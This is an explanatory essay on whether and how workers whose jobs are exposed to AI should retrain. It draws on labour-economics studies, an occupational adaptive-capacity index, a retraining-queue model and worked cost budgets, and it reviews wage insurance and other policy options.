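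The Burning Glass Institute has put results for more than 20,000 credentials online. In one example from its *Credential Value Index*, graduates of Codecademy's "Python Fundamentals" typically earn nearly $3,000 more within a year. Future Python courses may not lead to the same gain, now that AI agents write so much Python.

*Credential Fluency* (2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, compared over 1,000 large American employers and found stark differences in how they treat credentials. LinkedIn and the construction-software company Procore were among those that make good use of them. Before paying for a certificate, a worker can look up ten people who recently got the job they want and count how many list it. Where the law requires a license, as in much of healthcare, the worker has to get one.

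For most software jobs, finished work is likely to be better proof of skill. The developer who evaluated an agent on 20 software updates can show how they graded the results, which failure the automatic grader missed, and what the company decided. An interviewer can ask about any part of it. Athey and Palikot cite their earlier study of a program that helped women build portfolios of technical work, which had a large effect on their search for technology jobs. If the work belongs to an employer, the developer can repeat the evaluation on public software and publish the new evaluation.

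### Programs that train for particular jobs

Workers who can't get an interview on their own sometimes do much better through a program that has already persuaded employers to consider its graduates. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs in the United States. The programs prepare people on low incomes, mostly without college degrees, for jobs in one sector, such as health care, manufacturing or information technology.

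The trials covered 6,465 applicants. A lottery decided who got a place, so winners and losers should have been equally capable and motivated.

| Evaluation | Length of training | Effect on earnings in year 2 | Latest measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three programs | Weeks to months | +29% | No later figure |
| WorkAdvance, four providers | 2 to 32 weeks | +14% | +12% after six to seven years |
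| Year Up | 6 months of classes and a 6-month internship | +39% | +34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | 1 to 3 years | Slightly negative | +15% in year 11 |

Most of Project Quest's students were still in full-time education in the second year, so its early loss doesn't mean that it failed. Its later gains are large for a training program, and the effects of such programs have often faded.

Most of the lasting gain in earnings came from better-paid jobs. WorkAdvance raised employment at first. That effect had disappeared by the fifth and sixth years, but the gain in earnings remained. At Year Up, 46% of those offered a place by lottery were working for at least $15 an hour after 18 months, compared with 15% of those not offered one.

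The programs can also pay for themselves. At Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York that trains people for technology jobs, a place cost $4,459 more than the services other applicants found on their own. Over five years, people who got a place earned $28,661 more than those other applicants. St. Nick's Alliance used the same model in New York to train people for environmental cleanup, but it had little effect on their earnings. Even a well-designed program evidently has to lead to jobs that pay well.

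### What the successful programs share

The programs in these trials screen applicants, teach both a trade and how to behave at work, keep in touch with employers, and continue helping people after they start the job. Many lead to a credential that other employers in the sector accept. Katz and colleagues looked for the parts that matter most. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed some people in jobs without much training, and later trained more people before placing them. The results suggest that training is crucial and that screening and introductions alone wouldn't have produced the gains, but nobody randomized the providers' change in approach.

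Katz and colleagues also explain why employers don't provide such training themselves. Suppose a company spends $5,000 teaching someone a skill that every firm in the sector can use. If a competitor then hires that person for slightly more, the company has paid for its competitor's training. Workers could pay instead, but many can't borrow the money or tell which courses are good.

Employers trust the programs partly because of the screening, which also limits whom the programs can help. Depending on the provider, WorkAdvance applicants needed reading and math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, or a high school diploma. Some had to pass a drug test. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which discouraged people who were unsure about taking part. Screening doesn't inflate the measured effects, because everyone in the lottery had passed it. But nobody knows whether the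 people who were turned away would also gain 12% or 34%.

Programs that rely on ties to employers are also hard to expand, because staff have to keep track of which local companies are hiring and what they need. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of technology skills a decade later, and it raised earnings both times. Another city could copy its syllabus quickly but would need years to build the same kind of relationships with employers.

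People whom the screening excludes can still benefit from training. RAND, a research organization, evaluated a free course in basic digital skills in Washington, D.C., and Baltimore that mostly served young Black adults who had been unemployed for a long time. RAND reports in *This Digital Skills Training Tripled Job Rates. Why Didn't It Survive?* (2025) that the program closed despite its results. Workers can't count on even an effective program being available when they need it.

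### Retraining people whose jobs have gone

The sectoral trials mostly enrolled people on low incomes, many of whom were unemployed. Workers who have lost an established job start from higher pay, so a program has more lost income to replace. One long-running US program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for retraining for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained.

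Benjamin Hyman studied government help with retraining for displaced workers in "Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?" (2018), using earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Comparing people who got the help with people who didn't would be misleading, because their employers and regions differed. Hyman instead relied on differences between the government investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some investigators approved far more cases than others, and groups were assigned to them almost at random.

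Workers whose cases succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years than workers without help, but by the tenth year their annual earnings were no higher. Hyman's evidence suggests that training, rather than the extra benefits, produced the lasting part of the gain.

Katz and colleagues offer an explanation for why some gains last and others fade. Higher pay can last when a program teaches skills that employers chronically fail to provide, but if the skills are only temporarily scarce, pay falls back once enough other people learn them. The pattern in Hyman's study fits skills that lose their value over time, although the workers who received no help may simply have caught up.

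"How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?" (Hyman et al., 2025) used more than 1.6 million records of people in job programs to compare those who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who only got help looking for work. Training raised earnings for people from occupations with high AI exposure, though the gain was 25% smaller than for people from less exposed occupations.

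Among people from exposed occupations, those who trained for "AI-intensive" work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are retrainable, meaning that people who leave them earn more by moving toward AI-intensive work. For people leaving other occupations, AI-focused training may be the wrong choice.

People chose these courses rather than being assigned to them at random, so those who trained may have been more determined than those who only wanted help with a job search. The records show that office workers can retrain, but they end in 2023, and the jobs that were worth retraining for then may not be worth it now.

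### Why free training goes unused

Price and availability only partly explain why people don't retrain. Italy's public employment agencies offer short, free classes for jobs in high demand. According to Harvard Business Review's *Want workers to reskill?*, so few people signed up that the government asked Harvard Business School professor Raffaella Sadun to help find out why.

In *Unwilling to reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues (2025) had roughly 1,100 unemployed Italians choose between training options with different features. Economists can use such choices to work out how much money a feature is worth to people. Participants were willing to pay to retrain as IT assistants but would have needed compensation to retrain as construction technicians, although both are white-collar jobs in high demand.

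Expected pay and social status explained part of the difference, but the most important personal factor was whether people felt the job suited someone like them. This is a reason to be careful with lists of nearby occupations. A worker may be unable to imagine doing a job even if it shares most of its tasks with their current one.

Wrong beliefs were easier to change. Delfino and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants information about wages and job prospects, which raised their stated interest in retraining and the number who engaged with real courses. The effect was strongest for people who had been too pessimistic and didn't feel too far removed from the job. Alexia Delfino adds, writing for Bocconi University, that people may expect little from any course in places where course quality varies, such as Italy.

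Someone who keeps postponing a course might spend a day shadowing a person in the job it leads to before blaming a lack of discipline. If they still can't picture themselves doing that job, they can rule it out without having paid for the training.

### What a forced move costs

Displaced workers usually can't wait for a good offer the way people who choose when to move can. "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, gives the classic estimate of how much they lose. It followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years in their jobs through the 1970s and 1980s, and compared those who left shrinking firms with similar workers who stayed employed.

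Displaced workers lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings, and the loss was still about that large more than five years later. Their earnings began to fall before they left, as their firms got into trouble. Even those who found jobs at similar firms lost a lot, so moving to similar work protected them only partly. On a salary of $96,000, a 25% loss is $24,000 a year, or $120,000 over five years.

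Those figures are probably too high for a typical engineer today. The workers had spent years at one employer, many in heavy industry, and lost their jobs around a deep recession. An engineer with two years at a company has fewer company-specific advantages to lose.

In "Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss" (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job ads to measure how quickly each occupation's skill requirements were changing. When new jobs in their old occupation require skills they never needed before, workers who lack those skills move to a different occupation, where their existing skills are still useful but pay less.

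The strongest argument for learning a new skill before a layoff is that workers may not lose money for lacking it until they have to apply for another job. A programmer can keep a job for years without learning to work with AI agents, because the employer knows them and still needs them for the old codebase.

Early evidence on AI looks similar. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, October 2026) reports Goldman Sachs research on people who had lost AI-exposed jobs. Finding work took them about five weeks longer, and workers aged 35 and over did worst. It's too soon to know whether their losses will last as long as those in Pennsylvania, because most of the job losses that could be due to AI are less than three years old.

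### A budget for one move

The payback formula for courses assumed that students find a job on the day they finish. A realistic budget should also include the months of job searching and the lower starting pay. Suppose a programmer earns $96,000 and expects that salary to keep pace with inflation. They take a three-month online program at $79 a month, the top of the range Athey and Palikot give for longer Coursera programs, and then need four months to find a job. The new job pays $84,000 in the first year, rises by $6,000 a year, and levels off at $108,000 in the fifth.

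| | Quits to study | Studies and searches while employed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost during three months of study | $24,000 | $0 |
| Course fees | $237 | $237 |
| Pay lost during four months of searching | $32,000 | $0 |
| Lower pay in the first two years | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| **Largest total loss** | **$74,237** | **$18,237** |
| **Time in the new job until the loss is recovered** | **9.7 years** | **5.0 years** |

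Course fees have little effect on how long it takes to recover the costs of retraining. Even a $5,000 course would add only about five months, whereas quitting the job nearly doubles the time. A job search that lasted five weeks longer would add about $9,200 to the cost and another nine months to the recovery. Studying in the evenings might take nine months instead of three, but it would still be far cheaper than quitting.

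Either way, the new job's extra pay has to last. If half of it disappears after a few years because the skill has lost value, the programmer who quit may never recover the cost of quitting. The budget leaves out taxes, interest and health insurance, which in the United States often depends on the job. Even if the move would pay off in the long run, someone who quits needs enough savings to cover seven months of living costs.

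The calculation changes if the programmer has already lost the old job. Suppose they could find similar work at $84,000, also after four months of searching, with no prospect of a raise. Retraining first means going three more months without that lower salary, which costs $21,000 plus fees. If the new job pays the same as in the earlier calculation, the programmer recovers this in a little over three years. Full-time study can therefore be reasonable for an unemployed programmer even where it makes no sense for an employed one, provided the savings last and the new job is realistic.

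The table is worth filling in twice, once with the expected figures and once with a search twice as long and a starting salary 10% lower. If the savings would run out in the second case, the worker should look for a way to move in stages, perhaps by taking on some of the new work in their current job.

### Signs that a move isn't working

Earning more certificates without getting any interviews is the clearest sign that a job search isn't working. A worker can decide in advance how many applications to send without an interview before changing approach. If about one suitable application in twenty normally leads to an interview, sixty in a row without one would happen by bad luck less than 5% of the time. After those sixty, another course is unlikely to help unless several employers have named the same missing skill. It would be better to ask someone who hires for the job to read the application,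 or to get an introduction through a former colleague.

If a worker gets interviews but no offers, the problem is not the certificates. The worker may be unable to explain their own projects, may be asking for more money than the job pays, or may be competing with people who have done the job for years.

Starting again at entry level is sometimes necessary, but doing it repeatedly is expensive. In the budget above, the new job doesn't match the old salary until the third year. Someone who switches to another beginner's job every two years loses $18,000 each time and never reaches the years when higher pay would make up the loss, even if all that learning makes them look adaptable. Before a second restart, it makes sense to look for a job that pays for at least some of the skills learned in the last one, even if the field is less exciting.

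## Who cannot keep up, and what happens when many workers move at once

Moving to a new job in stages works best for someone with savings, several employers nearby and few other people trying to make the same move. Many workers have neither the savings nor enough employers nearby. If AI changes many jobs at the same time, these workers will all face more competition.

### Savings, age, skills and place

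Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built the index of adaptive capacity by occupation. It covers 356 US occupations with 95.9% of the workforce and combines four measures:

- *Net liquid wealth* is what the typical worker in the occupation owns, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt such as credit cards.
- *Skill transferability* is how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
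- *Local job density* is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation work.
- *Age* is the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre express each measure as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then take the mean of the four, with a high share of older workers lowering the score. An occupation that is 0.8 below average on wealth, 0.5 below on transferability, 0.2 below on density and 0.9 above on the share of older workers gets −0.6. They then rank the occupations, so a final score of 0.14 means about 14% of US workers are in occupations with less adaptive capacity.

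Evidence supports each measure. Manning and Aguirre cite Farber's finding that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people search for longer, though studies disagree on whether a longer search leads to better pay.

| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 0.22 |
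| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 1.7 million | 59% | 0.14 |
| Receptionists | 965,000 | 58% | 0.30 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 0.23 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 646,000 | 56% | 0.99 |
| Software testers | 200,000 | 60% | 0.97 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 64% | 0.97 |

About 37.1 million people work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. A companion article, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that 86% of those 6.1 million workers are women.

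The 6.1 million workers are all in ten occupations, and more than two-thirds of them are office clerks and secretaries. The total depends on the cutoff. Receptionists are just above the bottom quarter, and raising the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.30 would add them and three smaller occupations, for a total of about 7.4 million.

Exposed workers do better on the index mainly because they have more money and live in denser places. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with liquid wealth and 0.43 with density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. So a web developer's high score doesn't mean web development prepares people unusually well for other work. Computer programmers, the group whose numbers have already fallen, score only in the middle of the exposed occupations.

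The vulnerable occupations make up 2.4% to 6.9% of jobs, depending on the metropolitan area. They are most common in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. A laid-off clerk in Springfield, Illinois, may find the other large employers cutting the same kind of job.

An occupation's score is a poor guide to any one worker's prospects. Manning and colleagues compare two network architects who share the same high score. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries, while the other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The savings figure for an occupation can also come from as few as 15 people. Workers would learn more from checking their own savings, nearby employers and transferable skills than from looking up their occupation's score.

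### High exposure without job losses, and job losses without falling demand

Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, commented on an earlier draft of the index in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025). His main objection is that exposure is a poor guide to who will lose a job. Automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did, and demand for them collapsed. But a tool that files economists' expense reports only gives them more time for economics, much like the "focus" mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model. In research with Hampole and others, Papanikolaou finds that AI reduces employment when it affects an occupation's tasks broadly, but that a concentrated effect on a few tasks offsets the loss.

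Papanikolaou's other objection, which matters more for experienced engineers, is that demand for an occupation can grow while the people already in it lose out. Kogan, Papanikolaou and others followed individual American workers from 1980 to 2010 and separated technologies that saved labor from those that made workers more productive. The second kind raised employment in the occupations it affected, and new entrants earned more, but existing workers' earnings fell modestly. Older workers and those who earned more than their peers in the same occupation and industry lost most, often because they were laid off and had to take much worse-paid work.

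A senior engineer whose high pay reflects ten years with one codebase could therefore be worse off even if Levie is right that companies will need more software engineers. The index doesn't capture this risk well, because software engineers as a group have plenty of savings and are mostly in large cities.

The current evidence on AI differs from this history in one respect, because the people finding it harder to get work in exposed occupations are young. The index counts a young workforce as an advantage. That is reasonable for someone who has lost a job and can move or retrain, but being young doesn't help someone who can't get a first job. Papanikolaou adds that young workers have most of their wealth in future earnings, so they have more to lose if their skills become worthless.

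Papanikolaou would also like a version that includes housing, the main form of saving for many households, and weights each factor by how much it helps people who lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre weight the four factors equally for simplicity. They found that the main pattern holds under other methods, but results for individual occupations can change. Papanikolaou's summary of the earlier draft lists customer service workers among the vulnerable, but they aren't among the ten occupations in the January version.

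### When similar jobs shrink too

The most serious limit of the index is that it assumes the rest of the economy stays much the same. The studies behind it mostly followed people who lost jobs when one plant closed or one firm shrank. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative when a worker loses a job but related occupations remain stable. If AI affects a whole cluster of related occupations, the number of jobs available may matter more than anything about the worker.

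The formula for skill transferability makes the problem visible. Let $E_j$ be employment in occupation $j$, $g_j$ its projected growth, and $s_{ij}$ its similarity to the worker's occupation $i$:

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

Suppose a secretary could move into two occupations, each employing a million people. One has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.4, so transferability is 0.65. If AI then halves employment in the more similar occupation, transferability falls only to 0.57, even though the secretary's best option has stopped hiring and half a million people with nearly the same skills are looking for the same work.

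Workers won't get much warning from the growth figures either, because these are the Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that leave out any speed-up in technology. Manning and Aguirre also give the example of clerks who all move into child care. AI can do little of that work, but so many new applicants could still change its pay and job prospects.

### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models what happens when many people have to move at once. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in every version of the model, and only the speed changes. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. If $a$ is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, then:

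$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\,a\,(1-a)$$

A larger $\kappa$ means faster adoption. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes $2\ln 9/\kappa$ years, which is 14.6 years when $\kappa$ is 0.3 and 4.4 years when it is 1.

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually displace 35% of the workforce and has already displaced a tenth of those people. The remaining 31.5% of the workforce lose their jobs in both a slow and a fast scenario. Displacement peaks at about 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slow scenario, which would be about 4.5 million people in the United States, and at 8.75%, or about 15 million, in the fast one.

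Everyone who loses a job joins a queue for retraining and a new job. If $U$ people are in the queue, the number who get through it each year is:

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the most people the system can handle in a year, and $\rho$ is the rate at which each person would get through without crowding. Levy Yeyati estimates $\rho$ at 1.26 a year from federal training records, or about nine and a half months per person. In the main version, $Z$ is 2.625% of the workforce, the same as peak displacement on the slow path. The table shows the results for queues of different lengths.

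| People in the queue (share of workforce) | Number who finish per year | Average time to finish at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Once the queue is long, adding people to it makes everyone wait longer and barely increases the number who finish. Those who finish also arrive in larger groups, which lowers pay in the jobs they move to. In Levy Yeyati's model, if 65 of every 100 people work in those jobs and another 10 join them, pay falls by about 9%.

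Some people in the queue get a chance to leave the labor force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. They take it if it is worth more to them than continuing to wait. On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave, compared with 26% on the fast path. That is about 2.5 of every 100 people in the original workforce on the slow path and about 8 on the fast one, even though AI ends up doing the same amount of work on both.

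Levy Yeyati also calculates that, at the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs the rest of the queue 1.29 years of average earnings, mostly by making them wait longer. The displaced worker's own transition costs another 1.22 years. Five years after the peak, when the queue is shorter, one more displaced worker costs the others 0.46 years.

This gives individuals a reason to move early if a move looks likely anyway. Those who learn on the job may also wait less, because they don't need a training place, but they will still compete for the same openings.

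### What the queue model assumes

Levy Yeyati acknowledges that nobody has measured the capacity $Z$ and treats its value as a scenario assumption. The main scenario sets $Z$ equal to the slow path's peak need, so the fast path necessarily overloads the system. In its 2024 program year, the main federal program trained 37,119 people who had lost jobs, about 0.02% of the workforce. But most people find new work without that program, so the true capacity must be much higher.

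The 8% isn't a prediction either, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to make it match a 2024 survey of displaced workers. That survey recorded only who was out of the labor force on one date. The model does produce the increase to 26%. With half the capacity, the share rises from 24% to 45% instead.

Levy Yeyati tests the other assumptions by asking how much AI would have to raise productivity for the fast path to be worth its extra costs.

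| Assumption changed | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Twice the retraining capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the retraining capacity | 9.0% |
| AI eventually displaces 25% of the workforce | 3.8% |
| AI eventually displaces 45% | 9.9% |
| Time outside work is worth 30% of lost earnings instead of 58% | 9.5% |
| Time outside work is worth 72% | 6.1% |
| A different formula for the queue | 7.4% |

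The model's results depend heavily on capacity, the eventual amount of automation, and the value of time outside work, but hardly at all on the exact formula for the queue. Two OECD estimates of the gain from AI differ, at about 4.1% and 9.4%, so the model doesn't show whether faster adoption would be good or bad overall.

The most doubtful assumption is that automating 35% of work displaces 35% of workers. An engineer who hands coding to an agent and spends the time reviewing is not displaced. If most people adjust like that, displacement would be much smaller however fast automation happens. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, supports this view. In its model, AI depends on data from workers and improves drastically over 20 years, people can retrain, and long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%. However, the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking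 for work, the group that grows most in Levy Yeyati's model.

### If AI learns new tasks faster than people

In both models, displaced workers still have something to retrain for. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that this will last. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do a wide range of mental work. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities. If a machine took over the jobs in only one of these fields, people could switch to the others, but AI is affecting all three.

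Amodei also doesn't expect new kinds of work to provide jobs for displaced workers as they did before. Farm workers replaced by machinery could operate factory machines because the farm machinery couldn't. An AI that matches people's general abilities could also do the new jobs. And when it is bad at something, developers can often fix that in the next model, so workers who retrain for tasks AI does badly may find that it has since improved at them.

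Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, forecasts that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). He thinks AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its current pace, which he says is not certain (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

In "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh model how this could affect pay. They treat work as a large set of tasks that differ in complexity, with machines able to do more complex ones each year. While some tasks remain for people, wages can keep rising because machines make everything else cheap and plentiful. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also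 fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, leaving too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He points to mathematics, where models went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI companies also use their models to build better ones. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

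If Amodei and Patel are right, the advice to be adaptable would eventually stop being useful. People could still learn, but they would take months to learn something that the next model could do at once.

### Reasons to expect human work to last

Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the idea that people will have work even if machines are better at everything, because machines can't do it all at once. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can do either $500 worth of drug research or ten hours of a bookkeeper's work. If agents are scarce, companies will use them for research, and a bookkeeper's time could be worth up to $50 an hour. But if agents become so plentiful that an extra hour costs only $5, the same bookkeeping is worth 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage implies that people can find useful work, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

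Demand for human service is a better reason to expect some well-paid work to survive. Many patients want a human nurse, and people pay to hear live music although recordings are nearly free. It is hard to say how many jobs this demand would support. Nobody needs a human to process the payroll, so large numbers of clerks would have to move into very different work, as in Levy Yeyati's queue.

New occupations may also appear. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence about technologies that couldn't do the new jobs, but much weaker evidence about AI, which Amodei argues could do them too.

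So far, adoption has been slow enough for most workers to adjust. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes the economist Jon Hartley, whose research with three colleagues, like the Budget Lab's, finds no substantial disruption of the whole labor market yet. Workers still see a large risk to their jobs, especially those who have watched AI do their key tasks. Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant effect on the US labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

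Amodei's view has become less clear. In May, according to Fortune (2026), he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time, but he warned that AI is moving faster than past technologies. In June, he again saw a considerable chance of serious and lasting unemployment.

Today's models also lack basic learning abilities that most new employees have. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that this limits their productivity, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. A model may be excellent on its first day, but a colleague who has spent six months with a difficult client has learned things that the model hasn't. People have this advantage for now, though Patel expects it to disappear.

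Researchers who follow AI closely disagree about how soon it will surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil gives even odds of full automation by 2040.

A worker can include this uncertainty in the decision about how long to train. Let $h_s$ be the skill's half-life if full automation never comes, and $h_a$ the number of years within which full automation has an even chance of happening. If the risk is the same every year and the skill brings no extra pay afterwards, the combined half-life $h$ is given by:

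$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_s} + \frac{1}{h_a}$$

With Erdil's median, $h_a$ is about 14 years, which reduces a skill's half-life from five years to 3.7. The two-year course in the earlier example needed 3.8 years to break even, so it now falls just short, while the three-month course still pays for itself. Someone closer to Patel's view might set $h_a$ to four years, which reduces the half-life to 2.2 years. Only the three-month course at half the cost then pays for itself. The risk probably grows over time rather than staying constant, so these figures are slightly too pessimistic about the next few years.

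The replies are convincing against the claim that retraining is already pointless, but much less so about the 2030s. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, the risk of full automation is one more reason to prefer cheap, short training.

### Who should bear the risk

Some people object to telling workers to adapt. In *The Great Risk Shift* (2006), the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that American employers and governments had moved risks they once shared, such as illness and old age, onto individual families. Advice to be adaptable can shift the risk of automation onto workers in the same way. A company automates, keeps the savings, and leaves its former employees to pay for their own courses. Those who don't find work then seem to have failed to adapt.

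Levy Yeyati's results make this objection stronger. At the peak, each additional displaced worker costs workers as a group 2.51 years of average earnings, compared with 1.22 years if the same person lost their job five years later. At average earnings of $60,000 a year, delaying the layoff by five years would save workers about $77,000. An employer who pays none of this will automate now even if waiting would cost it only $10,000, however adaptable the employee is.

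Adaptability can also help one person without helping everyone. If 200 clerks apply for 20 places on a nursing course, the 20 who get in are better off, but the other 180 will miss out however adaptable they are.

The usual reply is that workers can't wait. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a system that outthinks experts in the several years Congress can take to act. An office clerk who expects to lose their job next year has to do something before then, whoever ought to pay for it.

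The reply gives the clerk the right advice for this month, but it doesn't answer the objection about who should pay. Amodei seems to agree, since the essay was published alongside Anthropic's own policy framework for job displacement. Workers with savings can follow the advice without much help, but it is unlikely to be enough for most of the 6.1 million clerks and others with the least adaptive capacity.

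### What institutions can add

*Wage insurance* replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Amodei supports it, along with training grants and tax credits for keeping staff, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic首席执行官：AI发展对劳动力市场影响大，政府应提供就业扶持*. The United States tried it for workers aged 50 and over as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Someone whose pay fell from $46,000 to $38,000 could get half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for two years.

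In "Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers" (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age cutoff for wage insurance. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program paid for itself. This is the best evidence for any of the four measures. But wage insurance helps only people who can find a new job, so it would help less when many people are competing for few jobs.

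*Paid training time* would replace the pay that people lose while they study. The evidence on how to fund it is discouraging. The Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers over 40. In "Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training" (2004), Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that workers just over 40 got more training, but almost entirely because employers had postponed training for those about to turn 40. In "The Impact of an Adult Education Voucher Program" (2012), Guido Schwerdt and colleagues studied a Swiss program that gave vouchers to randomly chosen adults. A year later, the vouchers had made no significant difference to average pay or employment. People with little education seemed to benefit most but were least likely to use them.

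Neither program paid people's wages while they studied, so a program that did might work better. The results suggest that it should be offered to people who wouldn't otherwise train, such as clerks with few savings, rather than to everyone.

*More training places* would shorten the queue directly. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling capacity cuts the cost that each displaced worker imposes on the others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. Evidence from American public colleges also supports this approach. David Deming and Christopher Walters found in "The Impact of Price Caps and Spending Cuts on U.S. Postsecondary Attainment" (2017) that when states spent more on the colleges, more students enrolled and finished, whereas changes in tuition made little difference.

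Extra training places help only if there are jobs at the end. In "Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?" (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly varied the share of young job seekers who got intensive job-search help in different parts of France. They reported that people who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. A program can therefore look successful in an ordinary trial even if it mostly changes who gets hired rather than how many people do.

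*Slower adoption* would reduce the peak without any new places. The evidence comes from models rather than trials. Levy Yeyati cites work by Beraja and Zorzi and by Lehr and Restrepo in which gradual automation leaves people better off, because displaced workers take time to move and often can't borrow. But slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. If the productivity gain is near the OECD's higher estimate, the fast path comes out ahead in Levy Yeyati's model once the value of time outside work is included. A government could get some of the same effect as slower adoption by encouraging companies to move staff to new work instead of laying them off. Kahn reports that Amodei wants companies to do this, and to use AI more for new products than for cutting costs.

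Wage insurance is probably the most useful measure for an older clerk who can get another office job at lower pay. It doesn't help someone who needs a training place, and getting a place is no use if employers have stopped hiring.

### When more retraining is the wrong answer

Four questions can help a worker decide whether to retrain again:

1. Will the extra pay last? Combine the skill's half-life with a guess about full automation, and compare the result with the payback time plus half the length of the course.
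2. Are recent graduates getting the job? Ask the school how long its last two groups took to find work. If the second took much longer, the queue is growing.
3. Will savings and benefits cover the course and a job search twice as long as expected?
4. Is a missing skill the reason employers say no? A course won't help if the real obstacle is location, age or a lack of openings.

If any answer is no, the worker should look for something other than full-time retraining.

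A 58-year-old secretary who has lost a $46,000 job and has $9,000 in savings might have two options. One is a similar office job, available now, at $36,000. The other is to train as a medical coder, who turns doctors' notes into billing codes. The course takes nine months of full-time study and costs $3,000, and finding a job at $48,000 would probably take another four months.

Retraining costs the secretary $39,000 in lost office pay over thirteen months, plus the course fee. If the secretary works until 65, the new job's higher salary brings in $71,000 more, so retraining pays off only if the chance of getting that job is above 59%. If AI takes over enough coding work to remove the extra pay after three years, the gain is only $36,000, and the secretary loses money even with a job guaranteed. The secretary's savings would also run out long before the thirteen months were over.

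The secretary should take the office job, which is also exposed to AI but pays now. Studying in the evenings would then risk only the $3,000 fee, which three months at the higher salary would recover. If the school's last group of graduates is still looking for work, the secretary should not enroll.
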